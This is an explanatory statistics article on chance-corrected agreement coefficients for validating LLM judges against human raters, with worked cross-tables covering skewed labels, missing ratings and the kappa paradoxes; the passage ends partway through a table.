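# Measuring agreement between LLM judges and human raters with Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC2

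## Comparing an LLM judge's ratings with human ratings

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate, label or compare outputs, usually text from other language models, in place of a human rater. To test whether its ratings can replace human ones, researchers have people rate a sample of the same outputs and measure how closely the two sets of ratings match. Percentage agreement is a poor measure because two raters will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 and AC2 all correct for chance agreement, but they estimate it differently and can give very different values for the same ratings.

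Researchers turned to LLM judges because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and older automatic measures do badly on open-ended text. BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, so a good answer in different words scores poorly. Most of the test questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, had no reference answer. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four computational linguistics conferences. They found that under 1% of papers used LLM judges before 2023. In 2025, 46% used LLM judges and 43% used human evaluation.

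Comparing LLM judges with human raters matters because the judges have known biases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) lists biases towards answers in a particular position, longer answers and the judge's own output. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) isolated the position effect by having judges compare a response with an identical copy, where the only sensible verdict is a tie. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, called a tie 99.6% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano did so only 42.3% of the time and, on average, strongly favoured the first copy.

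Yang and colleagues found that only 254 of the 679 papers with an LLM judge (37.4%) explicitly compared it with human judgments. Those 254 are under 8% of all 3,334 papers, most of which used no judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff mistakenly report this as under 8% of papers with a judge.

### The forms a rating can take

An item is one thing that a rater rates, such as a model's answer to one prompt. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judge prompts by whether they call for a score, a yes or no, a choice between two outputs or a selection from several options. The most important distinction for measuring agreement is whether the possible answers have an order.

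- Yes/no ratings have two possible answers, as when a judge decides whether an article supports a sentence or whether a response meets one criterion of a rubric. Every disagreement is the same size.
- Unordered categories are labels such as types of error. There can be many of them, but no label is closer to one than to another.
- Ordered scores, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness, do have distances. A person's 4 against a judge's 5 is a near miss, and a 1 against a 5 is not.
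- Pairwise preferences record which of two outputs is better. Some prompts force a choice, some allow a tie, and some distinguish "both good" from "both bad".

Gondara and colleagues had three LLM judges score 15,406 responses from 0 to 100. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, mostly multiples of five, and produced as many ties as a scale with seven to ten equally used levels would. Such scores form a fairly coarse ordered scale rather than a continuous measurement.

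The analyst also has to decide how to handle ties and abstentions before computing agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, work through 100 items for which the person and the judge could each answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". The two agree on 60% of items if the three answers count as separate categories, and on 70% if "cannot assess" counts as "unmet". Dropping every item on which either rater abstained leaves only 70 items, and the two agree on 71.4% of those.

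### The cross-table

Suppose a person and an LLM judge each decide, yes or no, whether 100 responses meet some criterion. A cross-table counts the items for each combination of answers. These counts come from another example by Rao and Callison-Burch:

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human: no | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The raters agreed on the 40 responses in the top left cell and the 30 in the bottom right, so observed agreement, or p_a, is 70 out of 100, or 0.70. The row and column totals give the marginals, which are how often each rater gives each answer across all responses. The person said yes to 50% of the responses and the judge to 60%, so the judge is somewhat more lenient.

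Observed agreement does not show that the judge is more lenient than the person. If the 10 and the 20 were swapped, agreement would still be 70%, but the judge would be the stricter of the two. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the swap also leaves kappa and the usual correlations unchanged. They recommend publishing the cross-table next to any coefficient, or at least the judge's precision (the share of its yes answers that the person agrees with, here 40 of 60) and recall (the share of the person's yes answers that the judge also gives, here 40 of 50).

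Judges with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often their errors are accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff built 60 versions of a judge from ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, and had each one mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as right or wrong. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Under the shortest prompt, however, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers marked as right, compared with 52.4% under the longest prompt.

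### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose that human raters label 90% of a chatbot's responses "safe". A judge that always answers "safe" agrees with them on 90% of items but misses every unsafe response. A judge that detects some of the rare cases may score hardly better. In a similar case from Rao and Callison-Burch, 10 of 100 items meet a rare criterion. A judge that finds five of them and raises no false alarms agrees with the human labels 95% of the time, only five points more than a judge that never marks the criterion as met.

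Ratings like these are skewed, meaning that most items fall in one category. The share of items in a category is its prevalence. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) shows how much agreement skew alone can produce. If 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests, two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the utterances. An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly below chance.

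Chance agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two raters who choose at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, and with three labels they agree a third of the time. This makes percentages from different studies hard to compare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, collects 13 studies in which judges and medical experts agreed on between 66% and 96% of items, with a median of 83%. Without knowing the mix of labels in each study, a reader can't tell whether the judge at 96% was better than the one at 83% or had a mix of labels that made chance agreement more likely.

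The usual remedy is to estimate how much agreement chance would produce, call it p_e, and rescale:

(p_a - p_e) / (1 - p_e)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The result is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often. All three families of coefficients fit this form, including Krippendorff's alpha, which is defined in terms of disagreement.

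The dispute is over p_e, not p_a, which is 0.70 in the cross-table above. For the same 100 pairs of ratings, the corrected value is 0.50 if p_e is 0.40 and 0.25 if p_e is 0.60.

When a published study reports both raw agreement and kappa, the formula can also be solved for p_e. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 to illustrate the effect of one category dominating. These values imply a p_e of about 0.51. Two evenly used labels would give 0.50, so if the ratings were yes/no, chance correction would cause nearly the same drop in balanced data, and skew explains little of it.

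### Agreement, correlation and accuracy

Many validations of LLM judges report a correlation instead of an agreement coefficient. Rank correlations such as Spearman's rho measure how closely two raters' orderings of the items match, and Pearson's r measures how closely their scores follow a straight line. Neither requires the scores to be equal. If a person scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are perfect even though the two never give an answer the same score. For this reason, *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) warns against interpreting correlation as reliability in the strict sense.

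*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users evaluate language models, compared its judge with three human raters by rank correlation and found that the judge agreed with the humans about as closely as they agreed with each other. It also compared average scores, which showed what the correlation alone would not have, that the judge scored higher than the humans and put a wider gap between model families. Work that participants had produced with GPT-family models averaged 3.85 from the judge and 3.52 from the humans, while work produced with Claude-family models averaged 3.56 and 3.40. The gap between the two families was therefore 0.29 on the judge's scores and 0.12 on the human scores.

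Whether such an offset matters depends on how the ratings are used. A judge that adds a point to every rating can still show a researcher which of several answers is best, but the offset is a problem for someone who sets a pass mark on the human scale. For yes/no ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b are equal, so reporting all three provides no more evidence than reporting one.

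Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge matches a reference label. In the cross-table, accuracy and observed agreement are both 70%, but accuracy assumes the human label is correct, while agreement treats both raters as fallible. Gondara and colleagues avoid the word "accuracy" because their reference scores came from GPT-4, not people. The accuracies of 92.7% to 98.3% that Vaugrante and Hagendorff report call for similar caution, because the study used the judges' own verdicts as the correct labels wherever at least 90% of the 60 versions agreed, and only the remaining 47 items were labeled by hand.

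When the reference ratings come from people, measured agreement also depends on which people gave them and how the researchers combined them. One judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Agreeing with at least one expert is easier by definition, and it gets easier as the experts disagree more.

### Reliability and validity

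Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, calls ratings reliable if they depend on the thing rated and the rater's own influence is negligible. Ratings are valid if they capture what the researcher set out to measure. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity, since raters who contradict each other cannot all be right, but they add that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, if the human raters and the LLM judge both favour long answers, they will agree well but their ratings will partly measure length, and no agreement coefficient can detect this, however it corrects for chance.

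Low agreement is ambiguous too. The judge may be poor, the instructions may be vague, or, as James stresses, the items may be open to more than one reading. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate sentences for sentiment and for toxicity on a seven-point scale, and the people agreed with each other less about toxicity. The judges also did worse on toxicity, where 83% of the judge versions differed from the average human score by a mean of more than half a point per sentence, compared with 3% for sentiment. Some of that extra error probably comes from the question rather than the judges.

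### The chance model and the weights

One choice that shapes every chance-corrected coefficient is its chance model. As Artstein and Poesio explain, chance agreement can't be observed directly, so each coefficient has to assume how raters would behave if they chose labels by luck alone. It might assume, for example, that each rater has a personal mix of labels, or that both share a common mix. These assumptions often lead to similar values of p_e when labels are balanced, but can lead to very different ones when labels are skewed. Skewed labels also give rise to the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low although the raters agree on nearly everything.

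The other choice is the weights, which set how much credit a near miss gets on an ordered scale. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared a judge's five-level scores with the combined scores of five experts on 135 examples. The judge matched the experts exactly on 66.7% of the examples and came within one level on 98.5%. Without weights, a third of the examples count as complete disagreements, although all but two of those were off by a single level. With weights, near misses get partial credit, which raises p_a. Weights also raise p_e, because raters who guess will sometimes land close to each other, so the corrected coefficient does not necessarily go up. The right amount of credit depends on how the scores are used. A one-level difference may be harmless when the scores are averaged, but serious when it moves an answer across a pass mark.

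## Algebra: how each coefficient defines agreement by chance

A little rearrangement shows where the coefficients differ:

(p_a - p_e) / (1 - p_e) = 1 - (1 - p_a) / (1 - p_e)

The right-hand side is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to expected disagreement. In the earlier cross-table, where the person and the judge agreed on 70 of 100 responses, observed disagreement is 0.30 for all the unweighted coefficients. They differ only in expected disagreement, 1 - p_e.

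### Cohen's kappa

Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into unordered categories. In Cohen's model of chance, each rater keeps their own mix of labels but hands the labels out without regard to the items. If rater A puts a share p_Ak of the items in category k, and rater B a share p_Bk, then

p_e = sum over all categories k of p_Ak × p_Bk

Cohen's kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance, p_e, from the marginals of the cross-table. By chance, the person and the judge would both say yes to 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 of the responses and both say no to 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, so p_e is 0.50. The observed agreement is 0.70, so kappa is (0.70 - 0.50) / (1 - 0.50) = 0.400.

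Multiplying the shares gives the probability of agreement only if the two sets of ratings are statistically independent. Gwet makes this objection in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of the handbook on rater reliability. Two competent raters do not produce independent labels, so p_e is not the share of items on which they agreed by luck.

Whether this matters depends on what the correction is for. If p_e only sets the zero point, it doesn't have to describe anything that happened, and a kappa of 0 means that knowing the person's label doesn't help predict the judge's. But Cohen described kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration", which implies that 50 of the 70 agreements in the cross-table were luck. That is implausible, because guessing between two labels produces about as many disagreements as agreements,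 and the table has only 30 disagreements.

Kappa also depends on which ratings go into the marginals. LLM judges often grade each response against several criteria, and an analyst can compute one kappa per criterion or a single kappa for all the decisions together. Suppose 80% of items meet one criterion, with a kappa of 0.9, and 5% meet another, with a kappa of 0.2. The two kappas average 0.55, but Rao and Callison-Burch, who give this example, put the kappa for the combined decisions near 0.85.

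The algebra suggests that the high combined kappa comes from lower chance agreement, rather than from the easy criterion, to which they attribute it. If both criteria have the same number of items, and the judge and the person say yes at the same rate on each, they disagree on 3.2% of items for the common, easy criterion and 7.6% for the rare, hard one. Most of the disagreements therefore come from the hard criterion. Combining the two produces a fairly even mix of yes and no, which lowers p_e to 0.51, from 0.68 for the common criterion and 0.905 for the rare one, and gives a combined kappa of 0.89.

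### Scott's pi

Scott had published a similar coefficient, pi, in 1955. Scott's chance model has one mix of labels for both raters, which is the average of their two mixes. Let pi_k stand for this pooled share of category k:

pi_k = (p_Ak + p_Bk) / 2

p_e = sum over all categories k of pi_k²

The pooled shares in the cross-table are 0.55 for yes and 0.45 for no. Chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and pi is 0.195 / 0.495, or 0.394.

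Pi's chance agreement exceeds kappa's whenever the raters' marginals differ. For each category, pi squares the average of the two raters' shares, while kappa multiplies the shares together. Pi's term is larger by the square of half the difference between the shares. The shares here differ by 0.10 in both categories, so pi's chance agreement is higher by 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Pi can therefore never be higher than kappa, and the two are equal only if the raters have identical marginals or agree on everything.

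Cohen objected that pi assumes all raters have the same tendency to use each category. In AgreeStat's chapter, Gwet replies that Scott made no such assumption and was interested only in how often the raters used each category. The chapter also cites Krippendorff's objection to kappa, that the statistical independence of two raters has little to do with how people code data.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a person says yes to 10% of responses and a judge says yes to 90%, and the judge's answers are unrelated to the person's. They agree on 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% of responses. Kappa is 0 because its p_e is also 0.18, the agreement expected from independent raters with those marginals. The pooled share of yes is 50%, so Scott's p_e is 0.50 and pi is -0.64.

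Both values are correct, but they measure different things. The kappa value means that the judge's labels carry no information about the person's. The pi value means that the judge would be a far worse substitute for the person than a rater who drew labels at random from the judge's and the person's combined labels. If an LLM judge is meant to replace human raters, a very different yes rate is an error, and pi penalizes it in full.

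In 1993, Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed a "bias-adjusted" kappa that would not go up merely because two raters had different marginals. Gwet notes in an earlier edition of AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* that this coefficient is identical to Scott's pi.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha comes from content analysis, a field in which trained coders sort texts into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

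alpha = 1 - D_o / D_e

where D_o is observed disagreement and D_e is expected disagreement. For unordered labels every mismatch counts as 1. For ordered scales a distance function makes near misses count for less.

Krippendorff computes both quantities from a coincidence matrix, which counts pairs of ratings instead of items. With two raters, each item goes into the matrix twice, once as the pair (person, judge) and once as the pair (judge, person). The 40 responses with two yes answers become 80 yes-yes pairs, and the 30 with two no answers become 60 no-no pairs. Each of the 30 disagreements adds one yes-no pair and one no-yes pair:

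| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| No | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The totals now count ratings, 200 in all. The matrix is symmetric and doesn't record who gave which rating, so the 10 responses that only the person accepted and the 20 that only the judge accepted are counted in the same cells.

D_o is the share of pairs that do not match, 60 / 200 = 0.30. D_e is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from the 200 would differ. Krippendorff draws them without replacement, because a rating cannot form a pair with itself. The chance of drawing a yes and then a no is 110/200 × 90/199, and the reverse order is equally likely, so D_e is 0.4975. Alpha is 1 - 0.30 / 0.4975, or 0.397. Drawing with replacement would give 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, which is Scott's expected disagreement.

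### Gwet's AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from two premises. Chance agreement can occur only when at least one rater labels an item at random, and only an unknown portion of the ratings is random. Gwet therefore multiplies the probability that a random rating leads to agreement by an estimate of how common random ratings are, which is highest when the labels are evenly split. With q categories, the result is

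p_e = (sum over all categories k of pi_k × (1 - pi_k)) / (q - 1)

where pi_k is the same pooled share as in Scott's coefficient. For the cross-table, p_e is 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495, and AC1 is 0.205 / 0.505, or 0.406. "AC" stands for agreement coefficient. The 1 marks a correction that covers full agreement only, and AC2 extends it to partial agreement.

AC1's p_e also equals (1 - Scott's p_e) / (q - 1), so with two labels the two values of p_e add up to 1.

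AC1's formula includes the number of categories, q, so adding a category that nobody uses can change the coefficient. Suppose the LLM judge's prompt also offers "cannot assess" and neither the judge nor the person ever picks it. Then q is 3 instead of 2, AC1's p_e halves to 0.2475, and AC1 rises from 0.406 to 0.601 with the same ratings. Kappa, pi and alpha do not change, because an unused category adds zero to their sums.

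The simplest chance-corrected coefficient has a similar weakness. It sets p_e to 1/q, as if raters picked every category equally often, and has several names, including the S coefficient, the G-index and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient. Its value for the cross-table is 0.400, or 0.550 with the unused third category. Critics say that this lets a researcher inflate agreement by adding dummy categories. Gwet answers in AgreeStat's chapter that doing so would be malpractice, which a statistical formula should not have to prevent. That answer covers only deliberate padding. Developers have good reasons to offer a judge a "cannot assess" category, so a published AC1 should be reported with the number of categories used to calculate it.

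### Why the values are close for balanced labels

| Coefficient | Source of chance agreement | p_e | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | One label from each rater's own marginals | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Scott's pi | Two labels from the pooled marginals | 0.505 | 0.394 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two ratings from the pool, without replacement | 0.503 | 0.397 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Random ratings on an estimated share of items | 0.495 | 0.406 |

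If the pooled ratings use q categories equally often, Scott's p_e and AC1's p_e equal 1/q, and alpha's differs slightly because it is calculated by drawing ratings without replacement. Kappa's p_e is 1/q if at least one rater uses the categories equally often, as the human rater in the cross-table does.

Small departures from balance change chance agreement little because their effect grows with the square of the imbalance. If the pooled share of yes is 0.5 + d, p_e is 0.5 + 2d² for Scott's pi and 0.5 - 2d² for AC1. A share of 55% moves each by 0.005. At 60%, the values are 0.52 and 0.48, so the same observed agreement of 0.70 gives a pi of 0.375 and an AC1 of 0.423.

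In a similar example from AgreeStat's chapter, two raters agree on 75 of 100 items, and one uses the first category for 55% of the items while the other uses it for 40%. Kappa is 0.510, pi 0.499, and alpha and AC1 both 0.501. Differences of this size are well within sampling error. With 100 items, the standard error of kappa in the cross-table is about 0.09, while the largest gap between the four coefficients is 0.012.

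### Three or more raters

Fleiss extended chance correction to many raters in 1971. With R raters there is no single yes or no to the question of whether they agreed on an item, so Fleiss counts pairs of raters. If r_k of them chose category k, the share of pairs that agree on the item is

(sum over all categories k of r_k × (r_k - 1)) / (R × (R - 1))

and p_a is the average of this share over all items. For chance agreement, Fleiss adds up the squares of the pooled category shares, as Scott did. Fleiss' kappa is therefore an extension of Scott's pi, despite its name, and for the two raters in the cross-table it gives 0.394 and not 0.400.

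Suppose two people and a judge rate three responses. All three say yes to the first response and no to the third. On the second, both people say yes and the judge says no, so only one of the three pairs of raters agrees. p_a is (1 + 1/3 + 1) / 3 = 0.778. Five of the nine ratings are yes, so p_e is (5/9)² + (4/9)² = 0.506, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.55.

AC1 extends in the same way. It uses the same pairwise p_a, but calculates p_e with its own formula from the category shares pooled across all raters. For the three responses, p_e is 2 × 5/9 × 4/9 = 0.494 and AC1 is 0.56.

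Conger's 1980 extension does preserve Cohen's idea. As Gwet's 2008 paper describes it, Conger averages the observed agreement and Cohen's chance agreement over all pairs of raters, so each rater keeps their own marginals.

The raters in these formulas can also be repeated runs of one model. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score each response in the BIGGEN-Bench benchmark five times on a 1 to 5 scale. Alpha across the five scores, computed with a distance function for graded scales, was 0.908, and the average of the five scores had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores. Removing both the scoring criteria and the reference answer from the prompt lowered alpha only to 0.896 but lowered the correlation to 0.487. Alpha across runs measures how consistent the judge is with itself, which is a poor guide to whether people would agree with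 it.

### Missing ratings

Validation data often have gaps because people rate different subsets of the items or a judge returns an answer the software cannot read. Fleiss' original formula requires the same number of ratings for every item, but Krippendorff designed alpha to allow the number to vary.

Take the same two people and judge, and add a fourth response that Person B skipped:

| Response | Person A | Person B | Judge |
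|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | missing | no |

To fill the coincidence matrix, the analyst lists every ordered pair of ratings for each response and counts each pair as 1 / (m - 1), where m is the number of ratings the response received. Without this weighting, responses with many ratings would dominate, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of ratings.

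Response 1 has three ratings, which form six ordered yes-yes pairs. Each counts as 1/2, so the response adds 3 to the yes-yes cell. Response 2 also has six pairs: two are yes-yes, two are yes-no and two are no-yes, so each of those cells gains 1. Response 3 adds 3 to the no-no cell. Response 4 has only two ratings, which form two ordered pairs that count in full, and it adds 2 to the no-no cell. Every response thus contributes as much to the matrix as it has ratings:

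| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Observed disagreement is 2/11, or 0.182. Expected disagreement is 2 × 5/11 × 6/10, or 0.545. Alpha is 1 - 0.182 / 0.545, or 0.667. If the analyst had discarded response 4 because one rating was missing, alpha would have been 0.60.

A single rating can't be compared with anything, so Krippendorff's method drops a response that has only one, from the totals as well as from the pairs. *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Gwet, 2015) explains that AC1 leaves such responses out of p_a but uses them to estimate the pooled shares in p_e. For the four responses above, AC1 is 0.676. If a fifth response had a single rating of yes, alpha would stay at 0.667 and AC1 would drop to 0.668.

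The coefficients also differ in how much an incomplete item counts. In an example from Krippendorff, four observers sort 12 items into five categories, and 7 of the 48 ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.743. For the same data, Gwet's 2015 paper reports 0.761 for a version of Fleiss' kappa that allows missing ratings, 0.763 for Conger's kappa and 0.775 for AC1.

Much of the difference comes from three items that had two or three ratings each and complete agreement. Alpha weights each item in proportion to its number of ratings, which gives an observed agreement of 0.80. The other coefficients weight all items with at least two ratings equally, which gives 0.818. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval for alpha runs from 0.42 to 1, so the data could not show which of these values is closer to the truth.

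Missing ratings can bias a coefficient even when it can still be computed. If people tend to skip the hardest responses, the remaining ratings will show more agreement than a complete set would have. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that when judges abstain, leaving out the abstentions measures agreement on the items that both raters chose to answer, which equals agreement on all items only under strong assumptions about why raters abstain. Yamauchi and colleagues avoided gaps by rerunning the judge with new random seeds until every response had a valid score. The number of retries also indicates how reliable the judge is, but alpha does not include it.

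### Alpha, Fleiss' kappa and Cohen's kappa

When no ratings are missing, alpha and Fleiss' kappa have the same observed disagreement and differ only in the way they draw ratings from the pool. With N items and R raters, the pool holds N × R ratings, and drawing without replacement multiplies the expected disagreement by NR / (NR - 1). Substituting this into the formula for alpha gives

alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 - Fleiss' kappa) / (NR)

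Rao and Callison-Burch prove this identity for yes/no ratings, and the same steps work for any number of unordered labels. The three complete responses above have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, so alpha is 0.55 + 0.45 / 9 = 0.60. In a more realistic case from Rao and Callison-Burch, three judges rate 100 items with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, and alpha is only 0.0013 higher.

For two raters, Fleiss' kappa equals Scott's pi, so alpha equals pi plus a small-sample correction of (1 - pi) / (2N). In the cross-table, alpha is 0.394 + 0.606 / 200 = 0.397.

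In the AgreeStat chapter, Gwet doubts that the correction is needed and calls its effect almost insignificant once there are about ten items. One of Krippendorff's examples suggests otherwise. Two observers rate ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Pi is 0.048 and alpha is 0.095, so the correction roughly doubles the coefficient, although both values are close to zero.

A good argument for the correction is that alpha would average 0 if all the ratings were shuffled at random across raters and items, because the average observed disagreement would equal alpha's expected disagreement. Pi would average slightly less than 0. With the sample sizes common in validations of LLM judges, the choice between alpha and pi makes no practical difference.

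The choice between alpha and Cohen's kappa can make a large difference. James wrongly states that the two are mathematically equivalent for two annotators with unordered labels and no missing values. In an example from Krippendorff's paper that meets these conditions, two observers sort 12 items into five unordered categories and agree on nine. Alpha is 0.692, Cohen's kappa is 0.684 and Scott's pi is 0.679.

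The gap there is small because the observers' marginals are similar. It grows when a judge is much more lenient than the person:

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Human: no | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on 60 of the 100 responses. Cohen's p_e is 0.50, because the person's answers are evenly split, and kappa is 0.200. The pooled share of yes is 0.65, so Scott's p_e is 0.545 and pi is 0.121. Alpha is 0.125. A researcher who computed alpha in one validation and kappa in another, believing them to be the same, could mistake the gap between them for a difference between two judges.

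### Kappa and the phi coefficient

Phi is Pearson's correlation for yes/no data, and machine-learning researchers know it as the Matthews correlation coefficient. Rao and Callison-Burch compare it with kappa by writing both in terms of the four cells of the cross-table. Call the cells a (both yes), b (only the person says yes), c (only the judge says yes) and d (both no), and let

A = (a + b) × (b + d)

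B = (a + c) × (c + d)

Then

kappa = 2 × (ad - bc) / (A + B)

phi = (ad - bc) / √(A × B)

The numerators are the same apart from the factor of 2, so the coefficients have the same sign. If that factor is moved into the denominator, kappa divides by the arithmetic mean of A and B, while phi divides by their geometric mean, which is never larger. Kappa is therefore never further from zero than phi. The two coefficients are equal when both are zero or when A equals B, which happens when the judge and the person say yes equally often.

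In the original cross-table, ad - bc is 1,000, A is 2,000 and B is 3,000, so kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408. For the lenient judge, ad - bc is 500, A is 1,000 and B is 4,000, so kappa is 0.200 and phi is 0.250.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting kappa next to phi because the gap between them reflects the difference in yes rates. The gap is not very sensitive to that difference. Yes rates that differ by 10 percentage points produce a gap of 0.008 in the original table, and a difference of 30 points produces a gap of 0.05 for the lenient judge. The ratio of kappa to phi depends only on the marginals, so the gap also shrinks as phi approaches zero, and a judge whose answers are unrelated to the person's shows no gap, however different its yes rate. Reporting the two yes rates directly is simpler and shows which rater is more lenient.

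Their advice on panels of judges needs a similar qualification. For yes/no ratings from several judges, they suggest reporting only one of Fleiss' kappa, alpha and the average phi across pairs of judges because, they argue, the three nearly coincide. Fleiss' kappa and alpha do nearly coincide in any complete data set of reasonable size. The average phi matches them only if all the judges say yes equally often, a condition included in their proof but not in their reporting checklist. For the person and the lenient judge, for example, phi is 0.250 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.121.

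## Algebra: what happens to each coefficient when one label is rare

Kappa, alpha and AC1 are nearly equal when raters use two labels about equally often, but they diverge as one label becomes rare. The table below describes two sets of 100 responses that a person and an LLM judge have each labeled yes or no. In each set, the person and the judge agree on 90 responses.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
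|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 45 | 1 |
| Both no | 45 | 89 |
| Only the person says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the judge says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the balanced set each rater says yes to half of the responses, and all three coefficients have a chance agreement of about 0.50. In the skewed set each rater says yes to 6%. Cohen's chance agreement is then 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.8872, which leaves only 0.1128 for agreement beyond chance. The observed agreement is 0.9000, so kappa is (0.9000 - 0.8872) / 0.1128 = 0.11. AC1 differs only in its chance agreement, which is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, so AC1 is (0.9000 - 0.1128) / 0.8872 = 0.89.

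Kappa's fall is easier to see by counting disagreements. Two unrelated raters who each say yes half the time would disagree on about 50 of 100 responses. The raters in the balanced set disagree on 10, a fifth as many. Two unrelated raters who each say yes to 6% would disagree on only about 11, so 10 disagreements is only slightly better than chance.

The judge also performs very differently on the yes cases in the two sets. It says yes to 45 of the 50 responses that the person accepted in the balanced set, but to only one of six in the skewed set. On the no cases it does slightly better in the skewed set, where it matches the person on 89 of 94, compared with 45 of 50 in the balanced set. A coefficient that falls sharply from the balanced set to the skewed set would suit someone who relies on the judge to find the rare cases, but not someone who only wants to know how often the two raters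 give the same answer.

### Chance agreement as a function of prevalence

Suppose that both raters say yes to the same share of responses, s. Then

p_e for kappa = s² + (1 - s)² = 1 - 2s(1 - s)

p_e for AC1 = 2s(1 - s)

Kappa's chance agreement is lowest, at 0.5, when s is one half, and it rises to 1 as s approaches 0 or 1. AC1's is the same curve upside down. It peaks at 0.5 and falls to 0 at both ends. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, it cannot exceed 0.5 even if some of the raters label items entirely at random. The next table holds observed agreement at 90% and changes only the share of yes:

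| Share of yes | p_e for kappa | Kappa | p_e for AC1 | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.580 | 0.76 | 0.420 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.680 | 0.69 | 0.320 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.820 | 0.44 | 0.180 | 0.88 |
| 6% | 0.887 | 0.11 | 0.113 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.905 | -0.05 | 0.095 | 0.89 |

Kappa falls by 0.11 as the share of yes, s, drops from 50% to 20%, and by a further 0.57 as s drops from 20% to 6%. Kappa equals 1 - D / (2s(1 - s)), where D is the observed disagreement, and the divisor shrinks towards zero as s falls. When only 5% to 10% of responses are yes, a small change in the mix of responses can therefore change kappa more than a real difference between two judges.

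AC1 changes little when one label is rare because its divisor, 1 - 2s(1 - s), always lies between 0.5 and 1. For yes/no ratings, this keeps AC1 between 2p_a - 1 and p_a, however common each label is. With 90% agreement, AC1 must be between 0.80 and 0.90, so it adds little to the observed agreement.

### The two kappa paradoxes

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. One is the pattern in the skewed set, where kappa is low despite high observed agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes an extreme case in which the raters agree on only one of the two labels, and kappa is negative while AC1 stays very close to the observed agreement. With more than two labels, the problem can affect a single category without being visible in the overall kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* therefore advises researchers to check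 the kappa of each category as well.

The other paradox concerns raters who use the labels at different rates. In both sets below, the person and the judge agree on 60 of 100 responses.

| | Similar yes rates | Different yes rates |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 45 | 25 |
| Only the person says yes | 15 | 35 |
| Only the judge says yes | 25 | 5 |
| Both no | 15 | 35 |
| Person's yes rate | 60% | 60% |
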